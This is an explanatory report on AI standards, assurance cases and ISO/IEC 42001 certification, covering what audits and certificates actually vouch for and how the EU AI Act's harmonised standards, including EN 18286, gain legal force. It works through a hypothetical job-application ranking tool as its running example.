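# AI standards, assurance cases and best-practice repositories: what they certify and how they are used in practice

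## What standards, assurance cases and best-practice repositories are

Companies, buyers and governments use technical standards, assurance cases and best-practice repositories to show that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. A technical standard is a published set of requirements or guidance, agreed in a standards body, that organisations can follow and auditors can check them against. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. It is called a safety case when the property is that the system is acceptably safe. A best-practice repository is a public collection of tools, methods, case studies or recommended measures.

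Standards, assurance cases and repositories serve different purposes. An audit against a standard can establish whether an organisation follows a required process. An assurance case addresses whether a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. People use a repository to find out what others have done about a similar problem. One can't substitute for another, since a company can follow its process exactly and still sell a poor system.

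Standards differ in what they cover. Some set out how to measure something, as ISO/IEC 24027 does for bias in AI systems. Others, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, cover how an organisation runs its processes rather than how its product performs. Electropedia, an online vocabulary for engineers, defines a standard in its entry *standard* (2013) as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. The need for consensus limits what a standard can contain, because a committee can only write down what its members already agree on. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) warns that best practice for checking AI systems is still emerging, and that certifying it too early may suggest a consensus that does not exist.

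The system for setting standards and checking things against them is much older than AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) dates from 1946. Its national members nominate experts, who draft standards in technical committees and put them to a vote. ISO publishes many standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the vocabulary the two use for checking things against standards began with the certification of traditional manufactured goods. It now also has to cover services, data, designs, people and whole organisations.

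### A tool that ranks job applications

Suppose a vendor sells a large employer a tool that ranks job applications, and recruiters start reading at the top of the list. According to the UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), such tools usually process the text of CVs and personal statements and score each candidate, in most cases by searching for keywords based on criteria the employer has set. Vendors often train these tools on records of past hiring, and the tools may then learn any bias the past recruiters had. They may also mark people down for gaps in employment, which affects parents, carers and people with long-term health conditions more than others.

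The employer is badly placed to see whether any of this is happening. Recruitment teams often have nobody in-house who can assess how a new technology performs, as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a UK government unit, noted in *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data driven tools* (2021). The vendor's own test results are some help, but they may not carry over to a new customer. In an invented example from the UK government, an employer pilots a ranking algorithm and finds that it performs 20% worse than in the results the supplier showed before the sale. The supplier guesses that the way the employer labels its data caused the drop.

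Applicants are worse off still. They may not know that software ranked the applications, in which case they cannot contest the ranking, and even if they do know, they cannot see the other CVs or the scores. Professional auditors can also lack the access they need. Depending on the audit, they may need the training data, the model itself or the records of how the vendor manages it, and firms often hesitate to share these for fear of exposing commercial secrets, according to the UK government's roadmap. People without access to the tool therefore have to rely on what someone who has examined it is willing to put in writing.

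Workday, whose personnel software more than 11,500 organisations use, is being sued in California. One applicant alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him, as Hale reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026). In court filings of 10 November 2026, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings on Bot Mutiny, a little-known website. Workday adds that two different firms built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches the features on and configures them. A court may reject these arguments, but if Workday's description of the product is right, a general assurance about "the Workday software"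 would mean rather little, because what one employer runs may differ a good deal from what another runs.

Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool offers the employer three documents. A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an outside auditor found that the vendor's management of AI met the standard, but it doesn't show whether the tool ranks people fairly. An assurance case would give the vendor's reasons and evidence for believing that this version ranks applicants fairly enough for these vacancies, and the employer could have a specialist check them for weaknesses. An entry in a public catalogue shows that a method for measuring bias exists and perhaps that the vendor reports having used it.

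### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any check of whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC classify these checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the vendor examines its own tool, for instance by comparing the scores of men and women before a release. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the tool, as an employer running a pilot does. Regulators and consumer organisations also count as second parties because they represent users' interests. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the tool.

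Whether a check is first-party depends on who controls it. If the vendor brings in a consultant who works on its behalf and under its direction, the check is still first-party, however reputable the consultant. An employer that receives an "external bias audit" therefore has reason to ask who set the questions and who could change the report.

A vendor's own statement that it has met the requirements is called a declaration, and a written statement to the same effect by an independent body is called certification. There is no special word for a customer's statement. ISO and IEC note that none of these is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, although some laws give legal weight to following particular standards.

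"Self-certification" is a contradiction under these definitions. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), until recently the world association of accreditation bodies, objected to the word in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017).

Third-party certification involves several kinds of organisation. A standards body, such as ISO, writes the requirements. ISO does not audit vendors or issue certificates, so a vendor's claim to be "certified by ISO" is false. A certification body, usually a private firm, audits the vendor and issues the certificate under its own name. An accreditation body, normally a national organisation such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, may have accredited the certification body, which means confirming that it is competent to certify. An international association coordinates the national accreditation bodies so that a certificate from one country is trusted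 in another. Since 1 January 2026 that association has been Global ACI, which has accreditation bodies and other members from 142 countries. It took over the work of the IAF and of a sister body for laboratories, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*.

Certification bodies can choose whether to seek accreditation, as ISO explains in *How to become a certification body*. The IAF, which as an association of accreditation bodies has an interest in the matter, called certificates issued without accreditation "of questionable value". ISO says that a certification body without accreditation may still be reputable. The company under audit chooses its own auditor, and ISO advises it to evaluate several certification bodies first. Accreditation is the main outside check on that relationship, and a buyer can look up an accredited certificate in a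 public database in a few minutes.

This chain is still underdeveloped for AI. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024 but described the quality of their goods and services as unclear. Certificates existed for people who assure AI systems, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

### What a document vouches for

Whoever signs a document about an AI system may be vouching for an organisation, a product, one version of a product in one context of use, or nothing beyond the publisher's own statement. Much of the confusion over these documents comes from mistaking what the signer is vouching for.

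ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, concerns how a company works, but buyers have long treated its certificates as judgements of the company's products. The IAF and ISO tried to correct this misreading in *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. According to that text, customers may expect a certified company to have worked out what they and the law require, to monitor its products against those requirements, and to correct faults, including those found after delivery, but they may not conclude that the product is superior or has itself been certified. The two bodies have since replaced the text with a broader one on management system certificates in general, as announced in IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019). The assurance about the company extends only to the activities, sites and systems that the auditor covered, which are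 listed in the certificate's scope statement, so a certificate for the vendor's payroll software has no bearing on the ranking tool.

Vouching for a product requires examining it. A laboratory can do this for a fire extinguisher by testing samples, because the factory goes on making the same thing. This works less well for software that vendors update and customers configure. In another of the UK government's invented cases, a tool for reviewing job descriptions passes its bias audit during procurement, but after a later update the number of female applicants falls and the supplier has to withdraw the update. BSI, the British standards body, does sell a product check for AI, which examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended. But in its 2025 roadmap, the UK government left the certification of AI products out of scope and said that a regime for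 it might yet emerge.

An assurance case is narrower than a product certificate and, for a buyer with a particular use in mind, potentially worth more. MITRE (2022), an American non-profit research organisation, defines it as a documented body of evidence for an argument that critical claims about a system hold "for a given application in a given environment". NIST's glossary entry *assurance case*, from the US standards institute, includes a definition that also calls for explicit assumptions. For the ranking tool, these might be that the employer uses version 4.2, that it recruits for warehouse jobs in one country, and that a recruiter reads every application below the cut-off. If the employer starts to rank applicants for managerial posts, or the vendor retrains the model, the old argument may no longer hold. Developers of the most capable AI models have a use for the same distinction.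 Their safety frameworks set out policies for the whole organisation, and a safety case would supply the analysis of one particular system, as proposed by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

Assurance cases also have a standard, ISO/IEC 15026-2. It sets requirements for the parts a case must have and how they connect, but the scope of its 2011 edition, printed in BSI's *Systems and software engineering*, expressly excludes requirements on the quality of the contents. A vendor could therefore write a case that conforms to the standard but is unconvincing. The assurance is only as good as the evidence and the people who have tried to find fault with it. If no one outside the vendor has tried, the employer has only the vendor's own opinion.

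A catalogue entry usually provides no assurance about the tool it lists, even when a respected institution hosts the catalogue. One of the best-known collections is the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Anyone may submit a tool, which can be software, a guideline or a staff workshop, and an automated process adds popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. The OECD says its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, yet a disclaimer on the same page reads "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". Perhaps the staff check a tool's description but not the tool itself. Either way, an employer can use the catalogue to find information about a vendor's bias test, but still has to find out whether the test works and whether the vendor ran it on the version of the product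 now for sale.

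## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers and how it is issued

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It applies to organisations that develop, sell or use AI systems. Auditors examine the organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to decide what AI to build or buy, look for problems and deal with them. Certification is voluntary and does not by itself show that the organisation complies with any law. For the EU AI Act, the European standards bodies published a separate standard, EN 18286, in July 2026.

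The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, according to a summary by DQS, a German certification body. A company that holds one of those certificates therefore already has many of the necessary processes. Seven clauses contain the general requirements. Among other things, senior managers must take responsibility for AI, and the organisation must assess risks, monitor how its systems perform, run internal audits and correct problems. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with particular risks.

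### What the organisation prepares

An organisation that wants a certificate first decides how much of itself the certificate will cover. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, by an industry group called the AIQI Consortium, the "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company. The vendor of the ranking tool could seek certification for the whole firm, the team that builds the tool, or a team that has nothing to do with it.

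Next, the organisation assesses the risks of its AI and, separately, the impact on individuals, groups and society. The vendor's risk assessment might cover a failed update or a lawsuit. Its impact assessment would cover the effects on applicants, including which of them the tool might push down the list and what they would lose as a result.

The organisation then goes through Annex A and chooses the controls that address what it has found. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls that apply and those that do not, with a reason for each exclusion. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". That is broadly right, although an organisation must justify leaving a control out.

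The controls fall into nine groups. In DQS's short form, these include "assessing impacts", "data for AI" and "information for stakeholders", along with policies, resources, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers and customers. Each control describes something an organisation must have or do, and none sets a pass mark. Under "assessing impacts", the vendor must have and use a procedure for working out how the tool affects applicants. But the vendor decides how large a gap between men's and women's scores is too large, because the standard sets no limit. An auditor may well object if the vendor has set no limit or ignores the one it set, but a vendor that sets a lax limit and keeps to it can conform.

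Outsiders struggle to find out what the controls are because ISO sells the standard and does not allow others to republish it. In *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks on suppliers' certificates, found that secondary sources agree on the total of 38 controls but disagree on how many belong to each group. It also counted 281 references to the standard in NIST's free table matching its AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001, and none led to an Annex A control. An employer that wants to know which controls a vendor left out has to ask for the statement of applicability.

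### The audit

Auditors work in two stages, according to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025), which draws on experience at Schellman, an American certification body. In stage 1, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reads the policies and other documents to see whether the management system is properly designed and the organisation is ready. In stage 2, which takes one to three weeks depending on the scope, the auditor interviews staff, watches how they work and collects evidence that they do what the documents describe. For the ranking tool, the auditor might ask for the impact assessment of a recent release, find out who approved it, and check whether the team fixed the problems it listed. The process does not require the auditor to run the tool on a batch of CVs.

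When an organisation's practice falls short of a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity and grades it as major or minor. Broadly, a major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, for example if nobody has ever carried out an impact assessment. A minor one is a lapse in a system that otherwise works, such as a missing approval on one assessment out of twenty. The organisation has to deal with the nonconformities before it gets the certificate.

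The grading of non-conformities matters when companies claim a clean audit. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM finished the process in under three months with "zero non-conformities". Another IBM post, *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework* by Le Hors and Leist, says "zero major non-conformities", which leaves room for minor ones. The certificate would not normally show whether there were any, because certification bodies don't list their findings on it.

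The certificate is valid for three years. In the second and third years, the auditor carries out a shorter surveillance audit, which focuses on operations, monitoring and corrective action and covers only a sample of the Annex A controls. Renewal requires a full audit.

Auditors have to sample because they can't read every record of a large company, and this limits what anyone can conclude from an audit. EY CertifyPoint, a certification body, says on an ISO 9001 *Certificate* it issued to Google that, because of the limits of sampling, nobody should read the document as a guarantee of how well the company performs. A new company may also have little practice to sample. The AIQI Consortium says that such a company may be able to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it is fully in business, if it can show that suitable policies and procedures are in place.

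### Who may issue a certificate

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets out what certification bodies must do when they audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Several of its rules protect their independence. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. It may visit before the audit to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready, but it may not recommend solutions. BSI offers a "voluntary and advisory" assessment before the audit to show clients their gaps and weaknesses (*AI management system certification*, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006 seems to allow this only if BSI leaves the client to work out how to close the gaps.

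The competence rules require fairly little AI experience. An auditor needs four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year of AI-related work, plus 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know about data quality, bias and impact assessment, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can have taken part in information security audits instead of the AI management audits otherwise required. A year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging whether a vendor's bias test is any good, though certification bodies may bring in outside technical experts.

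ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the client to declare before the audit whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead. A vendor could therefore obtain a certificate without the auditor ever seeing the ranking tool's code or training data.

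These requirements bind a certification body mainly through accreditation. According to Sigman, an accreditation body reviews the certification body's methods and the competence of its staff, watches it conduct an audit, and repeats these checks every year. An unaccredited body goes through none of this, and the difference caused confusion from the start. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to have the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard was out.

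Accreditation lagged behind ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited Schellman in September 2024, its first accreditation for the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, did not appear until July 2025, about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. Until then, accreditation bodies judged certifiers against more general requirements. BSI announced its UKAS accreditation in November 2025. An early certificate may rest on a good audit, but the auditor did not have to meet the AI-specific requirements in ISO/IEC 42006.

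Checking a certificate is also harder than it should be. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, found that the international database of certificates doesn't let buyers list the certificates a given body has issued. It also searched UKAS's public register in 2026, nine months after BSI's announcement, and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001. This is probably a gap in the records rather than a sign that the accreditation is doubtful, but a buyer who wants confirmation has to ask BSI or UKAS.

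### Reading a certificate line by line

MSECB's *SAP SE ISO 42001 Certificate* (2025), issued by a certification body in Quebec, certifies "the management system of SAP SE", a German business software company, at an address in Walldorf. This opening line covers how SAP runs its operations and names no product. MSECB found that the system meets the "management system requirements" of ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which does not establish whether SAP's AI is accurate, fair or safe.

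The certificate's scope is a management system "governing the usage of AI in SAP and SAP Products" and the supply of AI through those products. This covers both the AI that SAP's staff use and the AI that SAP sells, which is about as broad as a scope can be, so MSECB lists no product, model or version. A customer can infer that SAP's procedures ought to apply to a particular feature, but not that an auditor ever examined that feature.

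The certificate refers to version 1.5 of SAP's statement of applicability, dated 10 March 2026. Without that document, the reader can't tell whether SAP adopted all 38 controls. SAP has held a certificate since 30 September 2025, but this one is valid from 7 May 2026 and expires on 29 September 2028. MSECB probably reissued it after SAP revised its statement of applicability. If so, a customer with an older copy has a certificate for a different selection of controls.

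MSECB notes at the foot of the page that the certificate is subject to annual audits and that anyone can validate it by email. The text names no accreditation body, so a careful buyer would look for an accreditation mark or ask about accreditation in that email. ISO/IEC 42006 also calls for a statement that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, but this page does not include one.

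Automation Anywhere, which sells office automation software, has a more detailed certificate. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers the company's AI-based products, including features built on prompts and AI agents, and both its own models and those from other firms. It also lists the cloud services that host them, the San Jose office and the departments involved. The small print states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products or services are certified, although readers often assume that they are.

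A certificate's scope can also have little to do with what the customer is buying. Auditdata's *Certificate* covers the Danish company's use of AI to support its software development, consulting and internal processes. A customer can learn from it how Auditdata's staff work with AI, but little or nothing about any AI in the software the company sells.

### What AI companies hold certificates for

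The scope of a large technology company's certificate is usually a list of services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, named Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe when it announced its certificate in November 2024. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* lists its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. Google's certificate covers its Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models.

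Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its management system. It described the certification as independent validation that it had a "comprehensive framework" for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI. The certificate's scope is harder to find. In a help article, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and refers users of its consumer products to another page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, includes a date but no scope. Anthropic makes the certificate itself available through its online trust centre.

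It is unclear whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA, a think tank, says it does. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July 2026, lists the audits of its business products and does not include ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained a certificate since then, or CEPA may be mistaken.

Nobody keeps a reliable count of certificates. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), published by a company that sells auditor training, puts the number of certified organisations at roughly 350 worldwide by mid-2026. It attributes the figure to unnamed "industry compilations" and adds that no official register exists. BSI (2026) wrote in April that only "a small number" of organisations were certified. The true figure could be well above 350, because certification bodies don't have to publish their client lists in one place, but certificates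 are still rare compared with the number of companies that sell AI.

### What can go wrong while the certificate stays valid

Makers of HR software were among the early certificate holders. Workday, the company facing the lawsuit over its screening software, announced its certificate in June 2025. Workday (2025) called it an "accreditation", a term that properly applies to auditors. The certificate has little bearing on the lawsuit, because an audit of Workday's procedures cannot establish whether its software treated a particular applicant unfairly. Eightfold, which also sells hiring software, was certified as a developer of AI, a provider of AI services and a user of other firms' AI, according to its *Certified, recognized, trusted*. HRTech Cube's *Eightfold AI Achieves All Three Levels of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* says the scope includes controls for human oversight and for monitoring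 how the AI behaves, both of which a buyer of hiring software would want to see.

Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool holds an accredited certificate of this kind, and the tool is within its scope. The vendor could still keep its certificate in all of the following cases:

- The vendor tests a new version, finds that it scores women lower than men, and releases it because the difference is within the limit the vendor set for itself.
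- The tool marks people down for gaps in employment. The vendor's impact assessment dealt with sex and ethnicity at length, but nobody thought of carers, and the auditor didn't either.
- The vendor retrains the model a month after a surveillance audit, and the rankings shift. The auditor will not be back for eleven months. The AIQI Consortium says that no widely adopted standard fully deals with keeping a model's performance consistent through retraining.
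- The employer starts to use the tool for jobs it was never meant for, or recruiters stop reading below the top twenty names. The vendor's certificate doesn't extend to what its customers do. Microsoft tells its own customers that they need an assessor to examine how they have set up Copilot.

Other failures ought to put the certificate at risk. The vendor would breach the standard itself if nobody there had assessed the tool's effect on applicants, if no one were responsible for the tool, or if complaints about it went unanswered for months. The auditor would still have to find the problem, and the ranking tool may not be in that year's sample.

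If the scope leaves the tool out, the employer gets even less from the certificate. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man that sells workforce software, received its certificate in 2026 with no nonconformities. According to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026), it has since extended its "certified practices" to its newer products. A customer would need to see the scope statement to know whether the auditor looked at how Dynascale manages those products.

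Tesseract Academy recommends that buyers ask for the certificate number, the names of the certification body and the body that accredited it, the date of that accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and the statement of applicability or at least the list of excluded controls. For a hiring tool, it also makes sense to ask for the impact assessment, which the vendor must have and which is likely to contain more information about the tool than the certificate does.

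### Standards for testing products and agents

Finding out how the tool ranks people requires testing it. A tester could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or only in a two-year career break, and compare their rankings. The result would apply to the version of the tool and the kind of vacancy tested.

Standards for testing AI systems exist, but they are less settled than those for management systems. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems. The AIQI Consortium also points to ISO/IEC 4213 and ISO/IEC 29119-11 for evaluating performance, and expects further standards on language systems that would cover detecting made-up answers. These standards describe how to test and measure, but someone still has to decide what result is good enough, and for a hiring tool that decision is partly legal and moral.

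AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closer to a product certificate. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as answering a customer and issuing a refund. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that also works on insurance for agents. It combines requirements for the vendor's policies with tests in which outsiders try to make the agent misbehave. These tests can reveal that an agent leaks personal data even if the vendor has an excellent policy on leaks. But testers find only the failures they think to test for, and updates to the agent may introduce new ones.

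ISO/IEC 42006 notes that a scheme for certifying AI products can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so that auditors don't examine the same things twice. The product scheme would follow ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for product certification, and only such a scheme could lead to a mark on the product.

### The case for certifying a process, and the case against

The best argument for certifying the process is that AI products change too fast for a test to stay current. A bias test of version 4.2 is of limited use once the vendor ships version 4.3, but a vendor with a working process will test the new version too. Dayforce, another maker of personnel software, says its management system was meant to establish who is accountable at each stage and when a team should pause or escalate a problem. If an employer discovers that a tool penalises career breaks, the vendor's response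 depends heavily on whether it has someone responsible for handling such problems, a list of the customers running the same model, and an obligation to find the cause. The auditor can ask how the vendor handled the complaint at the next surveillance audit.

CEPA makes a more practical case for certification. Governments have been slow to set rules for AI, and a certificate at least gives corporate customers more than the vendor's own assurances, because it is evidence that an outsider has examined how the vendor manages AI. Small customers could not afford to do that examination themselves.

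The certificate is easy to misunderstand, and those who profit from it do not always discourage the misunderstanding. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* says the models themselves "are ISO 42001 certified", but IBM's certificate is for the management system behind them. BSI's brochure says certification "demonstrates ethical AI practices", but a company could meet every requirement of the standard and still build something many people consider unethical, provided that it assessed the impact, recorded its reasons and went ahead within its own policy.

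Outsiders also can't tell how strict the audits are, because there are no published figures on how many applicants fail or what auditors find. AWS, IBM and Dynascale all report clean or nearly clean results, but they may well have prepared thoroughly, and companies with worse results have no reason to publicize them.

Cost is another drawback of certification, at least for small firms. CEPA expects many companies to want both the ISO certificate and conformity with the new European standard, and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors. If the vendor of the ranking tool has ten employees, it may have to divert money and staff time from testing the tool to the audit.

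## How laws give AI standards legal force

ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards for AI are voluntary, but the EU AI Act gives vendors a legal reason to follow the European ones. The Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining that level. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a vendor that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the vendor as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

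The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985, when it began to limit its laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. The European Commission explained this in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A vendor may still prove by other means that it complies, but this is hard because it has to persuade a regulator that its own method is good enough. According to the Ombudsman's September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, following the harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance.

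### EN 18286 from request to citation

The first harmonised standard to complete the whole procedure for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It began with a request that the Commission issued in May 2023, before the Act was final. In 2025 the Commission replaced that request with one that matched the adopted text. Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of Europe's national standards bodies.

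CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies and draft the texts in working groups. The group that drafted EN 18286 also works on risk management and conformity assessment, and is chaired by an association of small businesses. At the time of its reply, the Commission had seven officials in JTC 21 as observers. They explain the Act to the experts and warn them of problems that would later prevent a citation, but they have no vote and do not write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials read all the drafts then in progress. They criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

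A completed draft goes out for public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. By October 2025 the work was so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would publish the first version of the standard and address any enquiry comments in the next. The enquiry on EN 18286 was due to start within weeks. CEN-CENELEC's later announcement of the finished standard does not mention a formal vote, so EN 18286 may have skipped it.

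CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Adoption alone gave the standard no legal effect. The Commission first had to assess it, so a vendor that fully complied with the standard would not yet have gained a presumption of conformity.

The Commission planned to do this with its own staff, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should fit EU law without interpreting it. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. This last criterion is a poor fit for a quality management standard, which is largely about the company. It makes more sense for the forthcoming standards on accuracy or cybersecurity.

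The Commission cited EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the presumption has applied since 14 October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's public announcement to 19 October. The standard took legal effect almost three and a half years after the first request.

The European Parliament or a member state can object that a cited standard falls short of the law it supports, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

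### What the citation covers

EN 18286 is written for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. In the running example, the provider is the vendor of the ranking tool. The provider must have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents, and must set out who is responsible for what.

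CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls the standard a "concrete framework for governance, life cycle control, documentation, and consistency". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says it also covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, and promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard can provide these safeguards only indirectly because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to the vendor's procedures and not to the tool.

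The Act deals with the product itself mainly in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission named these articles, but not Article 17, when it described the presumption of conformity in its standardisation request. In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the Commission treated Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard could give the presumption. Whatever the legal basis, a vendor that follows EN 18286 can rely on it for little beyond its quality management.

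In early December 2026 the standards on risk management, data, robustness and cybersecurity were still unfinished. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the key standards available by the end of the year, and the Commission would then still have to assess and cite each one. Until that happens, the vendor has to work out for itself what the requirements mean, such as what counts as sufficiently representative training data. For cybersecurity, it can partly rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them.

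### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The Commission examined whether JTC 21 could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. Adopting this international standard, which many companies already knew, could have saved JTC 21 time.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) objects that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the vendor discovers that its tool marks down people who have taken career breaks. If the vendor considers the risk to the company, it may decide that a lawsuit is unlikely and carry on. The AI Act requires it to start from the possible harm to applicants.

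ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of the impact on individuals and society, but it lets the organisation set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. A law that protects third parties can't leave that decision entirely to the company. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will probably have done part of the work for EN 18286, since it already has people, records and audits in place. The certificate by itself gives it no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

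CEN and CENELEC may still adopt an international standard that fits European law and submit it for assessment like any other standard.

### When a vendor may assess itself

The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses and names systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the ranking tool is a high-risk AI system. The Act makes exceptions for some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not for those that profile people, and a tool probably can't score applicants without profiling them.

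Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no independent inspection required. The Act calls this procedure "internal control" and applies it to most uses on its high-risk list. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the other requirements, and confirms that the way it designed the tool and monitors it matches the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers the tool in an EU database. If it later modifies the tool substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

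In ISO and IEC terms, this is a first-party check that ends in a declaration. For an employer, the CE mark on a hiring tool therefore means that the vendor has stated, under legal liability, that the tool complies. A regulator can later demand the documents and punish a false declaration, but the tool may be sold without anyone outside the company having examined it.

The quality of a standard matters more when vendors assess their own products. It is harder for a vendor to overrate its product if the standard requires reproducible tests with clear results. A vague standard gives the vendor a presumption of conformity without requiring it to change its practices.

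Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check products under EU law. A provider of biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist yet, it must use a notified body.

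AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, follows the procedure for that product. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act made clear that where the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that choice even if the AI component is high-risk. The amendment also lets notified bodies that already check such products assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026, because few bodies had been approved under the AI Act.

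### How late standards delayed the law

Under the original timetable, the vendor of the ranking tool would have had to comply from 2 August 2026. On that date, EN 18286 was three weeks old, the Commission had not cited it, and none of the other standards was ready.
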